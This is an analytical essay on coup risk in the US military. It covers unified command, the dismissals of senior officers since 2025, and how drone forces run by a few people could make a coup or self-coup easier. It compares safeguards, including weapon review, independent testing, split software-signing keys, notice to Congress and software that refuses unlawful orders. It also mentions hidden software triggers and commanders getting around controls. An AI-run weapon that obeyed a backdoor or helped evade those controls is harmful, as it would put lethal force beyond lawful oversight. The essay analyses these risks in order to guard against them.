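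In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says that a counterbalancing force must report to the regime independently of the military chain of command and have access to the places a coup would target. The Army and the Navy do not counterbalance each other by this definition, because American combat forces all answer to the Secretary of Defense. However, the services keep separate careers, budgets and loyalties, which could give their officers a reason to resist a general from another service. The 1986 act left most of that separation in place, so the check Dunlap described survived in the separate services, which he thought reformers would abolish next.

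Armed civilian agencies fit the definition better. In *Only 4 democracies have created paramilitary police squads since 1960*, De Bruin (2026) reaches that count by including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security. A force like ICE might oppose a military coup, but because it answers to the President, it would not be an obstacle to a self-coup and might help carry one out.

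### One rogue commander

Unified command gives subordinates less power to stall, so a single disloyal commander can more easily misuse forces within his region, for example by striking a neighboring country without authorization.

Seizing the national government would be much harder. Ten other combatant commanders have forces of their own, and most commands are responsible for places far from Washington. Northern Command covers the United States but has few combat units permanently assigned to it. The Secretary could also tell troops to stop obeying a rogue commander.

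France faced a similar revolt in April 1961, when four generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on radio and television and ordered soldiers not to follow them. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. Distance from Paris weakened the generals' position, as did their dependence on thousands of conscripts who could obey de Gaulle instead.

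De Gaulle's radio appeal to the troops during the 1961 Algiers putsch wouldn't have worked on drones. If a commander's own headquarters controls the software and the access codes, he can keep using his drones after most of his troops have deserted him. A regional commander still can't threaten Congress with short-range drones in the Persian Gulf. The commander of AutoWarCom could threaten it if he kept stocks of drones in the United States. If he also controlled the software of units in every region, he could interfere with other commanders' drones, which no regional commander can do.

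### Several officers acting together

Strong regional commanders can balance one another, as they did in Spain. The Spanish army was divided among captains general, each powerful in his own region. On February 23, 1981, a lieutenant colonel of the Civil Guard took the parliament hostage, and the captain general in Valencia put tanks on the streets. The other captains general hesitated or stayed loyal. King Juan Carlos telephoned them and then appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution, and the coup failed by the next day.

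American plotters would face the same difficulty of winning over several commanders who each fear being on the losing side. The act makes this slightly easier, because to control all the forces in a region they need one combatant commander instead of the heads of three or four service components. The Chairman could also be useful to them, because he speaks to every commander and can pass on orders without arousing suspicion. But he commands no forces, so they would still need the commanders.

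Automated forces change this problem more than the act did. In Singh's account, a coup depends on what many officers believe about one another. Drones don't form beliefs about who will win, so plotters need to persuade only the people who control them. If there are six of those people instead of six hundred, they can agree in private and don't have to risk a broadcast to win over the rest. De Bruin observes, in a passage that The Strategy Bridge quotes, that plotters who coordinate well in advance may need no "visible movements of troops at all" and can simply announce that they have taken power.

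The plotters would still have to persuade everyone else, including police, judges, governors and the remaining commanders, who would all be guessing whether the new rulers would last. The AI-coup argument described earlier depends on machines that could replace many of these people too. Automation would also help the plotters' opponents. A loyal commander with a few dozen operators could send drones against the plotters in minutes, without waiting to find out whether his infantry supported him.

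Counterbalancing could therefore work between automated forces, as long as the rivals really are separate. If the Army's drones and AutoWarCom's drones run the same software and one office approves the updates, the plotters may need only that office. Dividing the forces among eleven commanders would add no protection if somebody could ground all their machines at once.

### A self-coup from the top

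A leader who already holds office has most of the coordination done for him, because his orders travel through the normal chain of command and officers expect one another to obey. In the calculation above, each officer's *p* is high from the start, and an officer who hesitates has to fear that he is alone. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed the congress and suspended the constitution with the support of the armed forces, and he stayed in power for eight more years.

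Scholars disagree about whether to call such acts coups. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) addressed the question in *Forum* after the January 2021 attack on the U.S. Capitol. In November 2020, De Bruin had told Hamilton College that Trump's refusal to accept his defeat was not a coup attempt, partly because he had not yet acted illegally and she did not think the military would back him. A year later she wrote that his efforts to remain in power had shown her the limits of studying American civil-military relations separately from those of other countries.

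Unified command makes a self-coup easier to organize. Eisenhower wanted a short chain of command so that civilians could control the military, but a President who breaks the law can use the same chain. Before 1986, such a President would also have had to win over or remove service chiefs who could stall, although they were a poor safeguard.

The separate combatant commands offer little protection against a self-coup, in which the President gives the orders. They could counter a rogue commander because the Secretary and the President would be on their side. In a self-coup, other commanders could refuse to help the President, but they have no legal authority to stop a commander who agrees to help him.

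Automation adds to the advantage of a President who wants to stay in office unlawfully. He needs many officers in a crewed force to believe that the others will obey, and they can publicly lose that belief, as happened in Seoul in 2024. If the forces are automated, he may need only a small staff and one willing commander, and he nominates the commanders.

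## Who appoints, removes and rearranges the commanders

A President can replace an unwilling commander instead of persuading him. The 1986 act made each replacement matter more by putting authority over a whole region's forces in one post. Only eleven officers hold such posts, and a new one can reorganize the forces, suspend doubtful subordinates and issue new orders on his first day.

### How an officer gets a command

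The President nominates a combatant commander, usually on the Secretary of Defense's advice, and the Senate confirms the officer by simple majority. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives the Secretary an evaluation of the candidate's earlier joint service. The law limits the choice to officers with joint qualifications and experience, but the President can waive this requirement in the national interest. Trump used a similar waiver in 2025 to make Dan Caine the Chairman. The law normally requires a Chairman to have been Vice Chairman, a service chief or a combatant commander, and Caine, a retired three-star general, had held none of these posts. The Senate confirmed him 60 to 25.

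A four-star officer's rank comes with the post. One who leaves a command without getting another senior job drops back to two stars within about two months, so nearly all retire first. A commander who refuses an order therefore risks his rank as well as his job.

The Senate can reject or delay the President's nominees, but it can't keep an incumbent in place. Delays can also leave the services without confirmed leaders. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama held up more than 400 promotions for months over the Pentagon's abortion policy, and at one point the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps all lacked a confirmed chief.

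If a combatant commander leaves before the Senate confirms a successor, the deputy normally takes over with the same powers. Lieutenant General Evan Pettus was acting head of Southern Command on January 3, 2026, when American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Cyber Command's deputy was its acting commander for the last nine months of 2025. The Senate had confirmed both deputies for three-star jobs, but not for the commands they were running.

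### The removals since January 2025

The Chairman and the service chiefs have four-year terms. Combatant commanders have no fixed term but customarily serve about three years. All these officers serve at the President's pleasure, so he can remove them from their posts at any time, even during a fixed term, without a reason or anyone's consent. In peacetime he can't expel an officer from the armed forces without a court-martial, but an officer removed from command can no longer direct its forces.

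On February 21, 2025, Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the Chairman, less than 17 months into his term. Trump thanked him but gave no reason. Hegseth, who had called for Brown's dismissal and attacked the military's diversity programs before becoming Secretary, said Brown was honorable but not the right man for the moment. That same evening, Hegseth announced he was replacing the Navy's chief, the Air Force's vice chief and the top lawyers of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. He later said he did not want lawyers who would be roadblocks to a President's orders. Military lawyers review strike plans, so replacing them affects the use of force more directly than their rank suggests.

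The table lists the Chairman, the service chiefs and the combatant commanders who are publicly known to have left early.

| Officer | Post | Announced | Official reason | Reported or disputed reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Q. Brown | Chairman | February 2025 | Not the right man for the moment | Hegseth's hostility to diversity programs |
| Lisa Franchetti | Navy chief | February 2025 | None in detail | Hegseth had earlier suggested that the Navy chose her for her sex |
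| Timothy Haugh | Cyber Command | April 2025 | None | The activist Laura Loomer said she had urged Trump to fire him as disloyal |
| David Allvin | Air Force chief | August 2025 | Retirement, halfway through his term | Pentagon leaders reportedly wanted someone else |
| Alvin Holsey | Southern Command | October 2025 | Retirement | Doubts about strikes on boats, which the Pentagon denied |
| Randy George | Army chief | April 2026 | None | Hegseth reportedly wanted a chief closer to his own plans |

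Admiral Holsey's case matters most here because he was commanding a lethal campaign when he left. American forces had begun sinking boats in the Caribbean that September, saying the boats carried drugs. On October 16 Hegseth announced that Holsey, who had been in the job for about a year, would retire at the end of the year. The New York Times reported that Holsey had raised concerns about the mission and the attacks, which a Pentagon spokesman called false. The Wall Street Journal reported that Hegseth had asked him to leave. Holsey gave no public explanation, so the public doesn't know whether he objected to an order. The strikes continued under Pettus and then General Donovan.

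Hegseth also dismissed officers who advise and plan. In August 2025 he fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, two months after the agency's early assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. In October 2026 he removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, who ran strategy and plans for the Joint Staff. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) cites an anonymous source who attributed the removal to a lack of confidence. The CBS News headline, *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner over what official says were leaks*, gives a different explanation. Sylvia's predecessor, Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, had been pushed out a little over a year earlier after reported clashes with Hegseth. Trump was considering new attacks on Iran when Sylvia was removed, so the Chairman had to advise on a war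 while the top post on his planning staff was vacant.

Some departures remain unexplained. General Christopher Donahue gave up command of the Army's forces in Europe and Africa in July 2026 after 18 months. Sampson (2026) had reported the change a week earlier in *Gen. Christopher Donahue to unexpectedly relinquish command of Army Europe and Africa*. Donahue does not belong in the table because he led a service component, not a combatant command.

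### How unusual this is

The totals vary because sources count different departures. Miller (2026), in *Hegseth fires top Pentagon military planner*, put the number of military leaders fired or forced to retire under Hegseth at nearly two dozen. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* counted at least 20, but included civilians and people who resigned.

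Hegseth gave a much larger figure in a speech on September 30, 2026, saying the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals by firing them or cutting posts, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work"*. Cook describes the same cut as one Hegseth has promised for the coming months. The military has had roughly 800 active-duty generals and admirals in recent years, so a fifth would be about 160. The known dismissals are far fewer, so most of that reduction would have to come from abolishing posts.

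Earlier Presidents also removed senior officers, but less often. A rough count from the passage of the act to January 2025 finds five combatant commanders who left early under pressure or after friction with Washington:

- General Frederick Woerner of Southern Command in 1989
- Admiral Richard Macke of Pacific Command in 1995, after a remark about a rape case in Okinawa
- General Wesley Clark of European Command in 2000
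- Admiral William Fallon of Central Command in 2008
- General James Mattis of Central Command in 2013

| Early departures | October 1986 to January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 0 | 1 |
| Service chiefs | 4 | 3 |
| Combatant commanders | 5 | At least 2 |

The middle column covers four service chiefs. Secretaries of Defense dismissed two Air Force chiefs, Michael Dugan in 1990 and Michael Moseley in 2008. Frank Kelso and Ronald Fogleman retired early, both in the 1990s. The closest earlier case for a Chairman is General Peter Pace, whom President George W. Bush did not nominate in 2007 for a second two-year term.

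Early departures have become much more frequent, from nine in 38 years to at least six in less than two years. The comparison is inexact, because Clark and Kelso left only a few months ahead of schedule and officials seldom admit that a retirement was forced. The change is sharpest among the service chiefs and the Chairman, who advise rather than command forces. Nine of the eleven combatant commands have had no publicly known forced departure, so the record does not show a purge of the officers who command forces.

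### Redrawing the commands

A President can also change the posts themselves. Section 161 of Title 10 directs him to establish combatant commands and decide their force structure, with the Chairman's advice and through the Secretary. He does this in the Unified Command Plan, which sets out each command's missions and, for the regional ones, its boundaries. The Chairman must review these at least every two years and recommend any changes. Congress has no vote on the President's decisions, but outside wartime he must notify it within 60 days after he creates a command or significantly changes one.

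Presidents have freely rearranged the combatant commands. George W. Bush created Northern Command in 2002 and merged an earlier Space Command into Strategic Command the same year. In 2025 Donald Trump moved Greenland from European Command to Northern Command. The two main exceptions are Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, which a President can't abolish alone because Congress wrote them into law.

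In December 2025 The Washington Post reported a Pentagon plan to cut the number of combatant commands from eleven to eight. Northern and Southern Command would come under a new Americas Command, and Central, European and Africa Command under an International Command. The five regional commanders would no longer report directly to the Secretary, and most of their authority would pass to two officers. According to the Post, the defense bill then before Congress would withhold money for such changes until 60 days after the Pentagon had given lawmakers a detailed plan, including its costs and its effects on alliances. Trump signed the bill that month.

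There is no public sign that he has created either headquarters. Southern Command was still operating under its own name in October 2026. The Army has merged Army North, Army South and Forces Command into a Western Hemisphere Command at Fort Bragg (Sampson, 2025, *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure*). This put the Army's forces for both American regions under one headquarters, which would make it easier to merge the two combatant commands later. For operations, though, the Army commander still answers to two combatant commanders. In August 2026, *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere* (Peralta, 2026) reported further reshaping across the Americas.

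There are reasonable arguments for the merger plan. Drug routes and missile threats cross the line between Northern and Southern Command, and every four-star headquarters needs its own large staff. The merger would also leave a President with fewer commanders to choose, whether for ability or for obedience. A plot that needed several commanders would then need fewer of them, and each would control more forces.

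### What Congress has proposed

Sections 911 to 916 of the Senate's defense policy bill, S. 4784, would write six regional commands into law: Africa, Central, European, Northern, Southern and Indo-Pacific. The President "shall establish" each command under a four-star officer whom the Senate confirms. Each commander would have authority over all planning, operations and security cooperation in the region. A President who wanted to replace Northern and Southern Command with an Americas Command would then have to ask Congress to change the law.

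The protection has gaps. The Senate Armed Services Committee left the assignment of forces to the Secretary, so he could keep a command but send most of its units elsewhere. The six sections also don't change the words in section 162 that let the President direct a different chain of command, so the President could arguably keep all six commanders and still route their orders through a seventh officer. The President can also dismiss the commanders, even though he can't abolish their commands.

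Section 507, on dismissals, would require the Secretary to notify the armed services committees within five days of a three- or four-star officer's early departure, stating who initiated it and on what basis. Within another 30 days, the Secretary would have to submit a signed report certifying whether the main reason was legitimate and not retaliation for honest military, intelligence, legal or risk assessments. The report would also have to state whether the officer had a chance to submit a statement and which senior officers had recommended the action. The December 2025 amendment already requires notice when a President removes a combatant commander, but section 507 would cover many more officers and require much more detail.

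If the certification requirement had applied to General Kruse's removal, Hegseth would have had to deny in writing that the Iran assessment was the main reason for it. A false denial would carry some risk if Congress later called witnesses. But the bill lists "loss of confidence" among the acceptable reasons, and a Secretary can claim that about almost anyone.

Admiral Holsey's case exposes a second weakness in the bill. It defines an early departure as one before a publicly announced retirement date or, if nobody has set a date, before 24 months in the post. Hegseth announced Holsey's retirement two months in advance, so he could argue that Holsey left on schedule and that no report was due. The committees could answer that the request to retire came before any date existed, and that the bill covers such requests. Congress could remove the doubt by defining an early departure as one before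 the end of a normal tour.

Two related sections would limit less public ways of acting against an officer. Section 502 would let the Secretary hold back an officer's nomination for 30 days. He would then have to forward it, remove the officer for proven misconduct or explain the delay to Congress in writing. Section 504 would require a substantiated finding from an official investigation before he could judge an officer's service unsatisfactory, which can lower the rank at which the officer retires.

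None of these sections is law. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on July 14, 2026, when a procedural vote of 50 to 46 fell short of the required 60 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*). They objected to the Iran war rather than to these sections. The House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The underlying committee text also requires notice when three- and four-star officers are removed (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*), so both chambers seem to want some version of section 507. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon at a time when some lawmakers regard the firings as politically motivated.

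The Senate bill had still not moved in late October (Cassidy and Swick, 2026, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*), and it lapses when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. These sections could still become law, because in several recent years committee leaders have negotiated a final text and Congress has passed it in December without the Senate voting on its own version.

Passing the sections may not be enough. Cassidy and Swick write that the administration has disputed Congress's authority to impose some of the limits in last year's law and has refused to follow others. They conclude that Congress would have to enforce its rules through funding, hearings and, as a last resort, impeachment.

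### Removal as control and removal as a search

Dismissal is the most direct way for an elected President to control a powerful officer. In April 1951 Harry Truman removed General Douglas MacArthur, the head of Far East Command, who had publicly opposed the policy of keeping the Korean War limited. The decision was very unpopular, and Senate committees held seven weeks of hearings. The Joint Chiefs supported Truman at the hearings, and the policy stood. If Truman had lacked the power to dismiss him, MacArthur, whom nobody had elected, could have kept pressing for a wider war while commanding the forces fighting it.

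Concentrated command makes this easier, as Eisenhower had argued. A President can change how a region's forces behave by replacing one officer, and voters know whom to blame for the result. Woerner had been reluctant to use force against Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega. President George H. W. Bush replaced him in 1989 with General Maxwell Thurman, who commanded the invasion that December. Bush had the right to a commander who believed in his policy, whether or not the invasion was justified. Hegseth's defenders can make the same argument about Holsey's departure, even if the report of Holsey's doubts is true.

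But the same power lets a President search for someone who will carry out an improper order. Suppose half of the eligible officers would refuse it. A President who can ask only one has an even chance of finding one who will obey. If he can fire two who refuse and ask a third, his chance is seven in eight. Even if four officers in five would refuse, he has about an even chance with three attempts and a two-in-three chance with five.

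But each attempt is public, which is the best protection against such a search. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating him. His attorney general resigned rather than do it, and the deputy attorney general refused and lost his job too. Within a few hours the third official in line, Robert Bork, had carried out the order, but the outrage helped force Nixon from office ten months later.

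Publicity works only if people can tell why an officer left. Most removals since January 2025 came with little or no explanation, so Congress can't tell whether the President was choosing his own team or punishing honest advice. Five former Secretaries of Defense, who had served Presidents of both parties, called the February 2025 dismissals reckless and asked for hearings. Other officers also have to guess at the reasons, and some may decide it is safer to keep their doubts to themselves, though the evidence for this is mostly anonymous and anecdotal.

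The services still limit the President's choice, since he normally picks from officers whom their boards have promoted over some thirty years. Most successors so far have been career officers of this kind. On the public record, Trump has used his lawful power to remove commanders far more often than his predecessors did and has explained the removals poorly, but there is no evidence that he removed a commander for refusing an unlawful order.

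A President who finds a willing commander for a crewed force still needs the cooperation of staffs, air wings and ships' companies who knew the previous commander and will wonder why he left. The crewed version of the 300-drone strike needed about 1,200 people on the night, and a President can't replace them all. In the version with prepared containers, the new commander would inherit the loaded drones and need about ten people, whom he could pick himself within days. The Senate's vote on his appointment would then provide much of the check on the President that those 1,200 people once did, but an acting commander would not have faced that vote.

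## Safeguards that would divide control again

A commander who can pick nearly everyone he needs can be restrained only if someone outside his command either controls something he needs before an attack, such as permission to field a weapon or the software that flies it, or learns of the attack soon enough to act. Six safeguards could provide this control or warning. They would have to address three dangers: a rogue commander, a few officers acting together, and a President who uses the force to stay in power unlawfully.

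Officials designed most of the existing rules to prevent weapons from attacking things their commanders did not intend. A weapon that does exactly what a disloyal commander wants can still comply with many of these rules.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

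The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs sign both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They must verify that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

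The directive does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, for weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, or for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The first exception could cover the 300-drone strike. If planners give each drone the coordinates of one radar, people have selected every target, however many drones one officer launches. If the drones search a valley for any missile launcher of a certain model, they need review, because the directive does not treat a type of target as a specific group.

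The directive requires combatant commanders to get approval before modifying an exempt weapon to operate outside the exceptions. A rogue commander could still ignore this rule if his headquarters controls the settings. He could also misuse an approved weapon, because the officials approve a type of weapon and not each attack. For the same reason, the review does not slow a strike, though it can delay a new weapon. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires another review.

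The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the responsible under secretaries or the Vice Chairman asks. The Secretary can also change the policy. Outsiders would struggle to judge how strictly the department applies it, because officials have said little about which weapons they have reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

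On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The order also calls for an annual review to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026). That aim would help against a rogue commander, but not against a President attempting a self-coup, who is at the top of the chain. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or limited human judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The 90-day deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to be public.

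### What the Senate and House bills would add

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in June that military AI needs legislation as well as Pentagon policy. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security agreed but wanted a general framework that lets the Defense Department move quickly, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

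Section 1647 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would write much of the directive into law. It would require, "to the maximum extent practicable", that operators be able to supervise a weapon and that commanders or operators be able to stop it at any stage. Both requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design", so a drone that flies without a radio link might be exempt.

The weapon would also have to record target selection data, its decision logic and its operators' actions. Such records could expose a commander who lied about an attack. But a one-way attack drone destroys its memory on impact, so the useful copy would be at the control station, and the section does not specify who keeps it.

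The Senate text has looser approval rules than the directive. For each approval, one official would verify the weapon after consulting the Vice Chairman, whereas the directive requires three officials. That official would be the under secretary for research or anyone the Secretary designates, and section 1647 does not bar the Secretary from designating the head of the drone command. However, each approval would expire after three years, while the directive sets no expiry date.

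The bill is also unclear about drones that search for a type of target. Its definition of an autonomous weapon excludes a weapon that only uses terminal guidance (steering in the last part of its flight) to find a "target class" chosen by a person. Its list of exceptions is narrower, covering only a target that a person has individually designated. A command that wanted to avoid review would rely on the definition's broader exclusion.

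| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Pentagon policy | Statute | Statute ordering a policy update |
| Approval | Three officials, twice | One official, twice, after consulting the Vice Chairman | Left largely to the Pentagon |
| Software that suggests targets | Outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon | Covered when used in lethal targeting | Covered, along with planning software |
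| Incidents | Monitoring of each weapon | Central repository inside the department | Reporting program for AI incidents |

The House text is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). But it reaches further in one respect, because it would require a policy on AI that can "materially influence operational decisions" about force, including software for operational planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). Covering planning software matters because it lets a commander do without most of his staff.

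The Senate's incident repository would collect reports of malfunctions, near misses and cases in which a weapon selected targets against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement. A strike that a disloyal commander intended would count only if it broke the rules of engagement, and he can write some of those rules himself. The House Armed Services Committee's bill includes a separate program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House program was an attempt to make Pentagon leaders legally responsible for telling Congress when a model operates outside legal bounds.

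Section 1647 would let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal, but it does not mention doubts about an order. Section 1653 would require rules under which everyone in the human chain of command can exercise control over an autonomous weapon. If engineers implemented this literally, the Secretary could recall drones that a rogue commander had launched, but a President could also overrule a commander who had recalled drones.

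Neither bill is law. The Senate text also says that it does not prevent the rapid deployment of military AI in a "national security crisis", a term it does not define.

### Testing by people who don't need the weapon

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. Two years later, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after poor results in tests that the office monitored. The Defense Department had spent about $1.8 billion on the gun.

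For automated forces, independent testers could check whether the recall command works, whether the logs are complete and whether someone in the field can alter the software. Section 1647 would make the Director or a designee responsible for this testing on every autonomous weapon it covers, however the department buys it. That seems to conflict with section 917, which would make the robotic command's own commander the main judge of cheaper systems. The bill has no rule for deciding whose view prevails if the commander passes a drone that the Director would fail.

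The office may be too small for the job. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Suppose a fault appears in one flight out of 100. With 300 test flights, testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If a smaller budget allowed only 100 flights, the chance would fall to 63 percent. A hidden instruction that responds only to a secret message would probably never appear in either set of flights. To find it, testers would need the source code and enough engineers to read it, so a cut in expert staff could do more harm than a cut in flights.

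Testing delays deployment. If an enemy changes its jamming every month, a drone held three months for a test report may be obsolete when it arrives. Testers could reduce the delay by testing and approving a range of settings in advance, then examining only changes outside it.

### Separating software release from command

Service program offices normally control the software in the weapons their services buy. A law could keep that arrangement for drones and enforce it with digital signatures. The service would use a secret key to sign each approved version of the software. Every drone would carry the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one, and would run only signed software. The commander could choose targets and launch times but could not change how the drones behave.

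Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. From 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the atomic bombs, and the Air Force had to get them from the commission before using them. In 1948 Truman refused to transfer them to the military, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Eisenhower moved most of the stockpile into military hands in the 1950s, as warning times shrank. From the early 1960s, the government fitted many weapons with electronic locks whose codes came from higher authority. The locks preserved some separation without the delay of fetching a bomb from another agency.

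A signature alone would not stop a commander from misusing approved software on drones he already has. The service could make each approval expire unless renewed. With a 30-day limit, a rogue commander could keep using his drones for up to 30 days after the service stopped renewing his approvals. A one-day limit would reduce that to a day at most, but an enemy could then ground the whole force by jamming the renewal signal. A wartime force would probably need the longer limit.

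The longer each release takes to certify, the longer the drones run outdated software. If the enemy changes its jamming every 30 days and certification takes 20, the drones have current software for only 10 days in each cycle. If certification takes three days, they have it for 27.

The people who release the software could also be disloyal, or could refuse to act. Congress could require each release to be signed by any two of three offices, for instance one each in the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. No single office could then corrupt the fleet, or ground it by refusing to sign.

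Pentagon policy is moving toward central control, under the portfolio manager, and toward faster releases. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect in September. Trump's June order also calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. This is reasonable protection against a company that might ground the fleet in wartime, and it would still let a service hold the key. But the Secretary can order a service to sign, so giving a service the key is a much stronger safeguard against officers than against the civilians above them.

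### Notice to Congress

Congress can learn about a strike without having to approve it. Section 1071 of the Senate bill would require the Secretary to report a lethal, capture or kinetic operation in writing within 48 hours. The report would have to identify the legal authority, the execute order, the official who could approve the attack, the target and any sign of civilian harm. Within seven days, the Secretary would add the chain of command, the rules of engagement and the number of weapons used.

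Section 1048 concerns standing permissions. It would require the Secretary to report by March 15 each year, for five years, on the rules of engagement in force during the previous calendar year, including any that a combatant commander had issued for his region. The report would list every "declared hostile force", meaning a group that troops may attack without first seeing a hostile act. The Secretary, the Pentagon's general counsel and the top lawyer of each service would certify that the rules comply with the law of war.

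Those signatures give military lawyers a chance to object, but they come late. If the Secretary loosened the rules in January 2028, Congress might not receive the report for about 14 months, until March 2029. Hegseth has also replaced several of the lawyers whose offices would sign. A rule requiring notice within a week of any change to the list of hostile forces would be a small burden and would give Congress a chance to act before many attacks took place.

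Notice does almost nothing to slow an operation, and an unlawful strike may be over before anyone in Congress reads about it. Notice is more useful against a continuing campaign or a self-coup because it gets information outside the executive branch, but Congress must still be willing to respond. Cassidy and Swick note that the Senate failed in September to pass a procedural resolution challenging Trump's war powers in Iran, and that Congress then adjourned until after the midterm elections.

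### Software that refuses unlawful orders

Designing machines to refuse illegal orders is the safeguard closest to a soldier's refusal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents doing government work should obey their superiors only within the law, refusing, for example, to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls agents that will break the law for whoever controls them "AI henchmen". Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

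The software that assigns a cheap drone's target could block some orders, although the drone's own flight computer could not. If a commander ordered a strike on the U.S. Capitol, the program would withhold the mission file, record the order and alert someone outside the command. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed something similar for armed robots in the late 2000s, with Army funding. His "ethical governor" would block an attack that violated rules stored in its memory, although an operator could override it.

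Military writing suggests several objections. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that a soldier should obey a lawful order from an authorized superior at once, without substituting his own views. Shanahan says a human must remain the "final decider", and a program with an absolute veto would violate that principle. Eisenhower's warning about unclear responsibility applies because a commander could blame the software for a failed mission. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could also try to provoke one, for instance by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks.

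Huntington's argument covers lawful orders, so it allows refusal of a plainly criminal one. The Pentagon's position does too. Liang reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A law-following system would refuse only uses that this standard already excludes, so the disagreement is over who decides what is lawful.

Software built to refuse unlawful orders could identify some of them easily, but leaders attempting a self-coup often offer a legal justification. The Insurrection Act lets a President use troops at home in some circumstances, and software can't easily tell whether his account of them is true. Requiring it to accept the opinions of the President's lawyers would let him make almost any order lawful on paper, but letting it reject them would give its designers a great deal of power over an elected President.

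Errors would also weaken this safeguard. If the software had wrongly refused one lawful order in 1,000 during the Iran campaign, it would have spared about 13 of the 13,000 targets and perhaps blocked no unlawful strikes. After 13 false alarms, staff would probably start overriding it out of habit. A better design might refuse only a short list of obvious crimes and require an official outside the command to approve any override.

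Refusal also depends on who can change the software, so it would work best with the split signing keys. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee could set such a requirement. Last year's defense act created this group of senior officials to make policy on the risks of advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank where O'Keefe has worked. But its members work for the Secretary, so Congress would have to set any requirement meant to bind him.

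### How the safeguards compare

The scores below are rough judgments. "High" means that the safeguard would probably let someone outside the plot stop it in advance, "some" means that it would make the plot harder to carry out or easier to expose, and "little" means that the plotters could mostly ignore the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who must agree, and when | Rogue commander | Few officers together | Self-coup | Who can set it aside alone |
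|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Three officials, before development and again before fielding | Some | Some | Little | Deputy Secretary by waiver, or Secretary by changing the policy |
| Senate weapon rules | One official, at the same two stages | Some | Some | Little | Secretary in part, by choosing the official and judging what is practicable |
| Outside testing | Test director, before fielding and after major changes | Some | Some | Little | President, by replacing the director |
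| Split software release | Signing offices, at each update or renewal | High if approvals expire | High if two offices must sign | Little | Secretary, unless a law forbids it |
| Notice to Congress | Nobody; Congress learns afterwards | Little | Little | Some | Nobody lawfully, but the Secretary could withhold it |
| Built-in refusal | The software, when it receives the order | High if he can't change it | Some | Some if a law protects the settings | Secretary, unless a law requires it |

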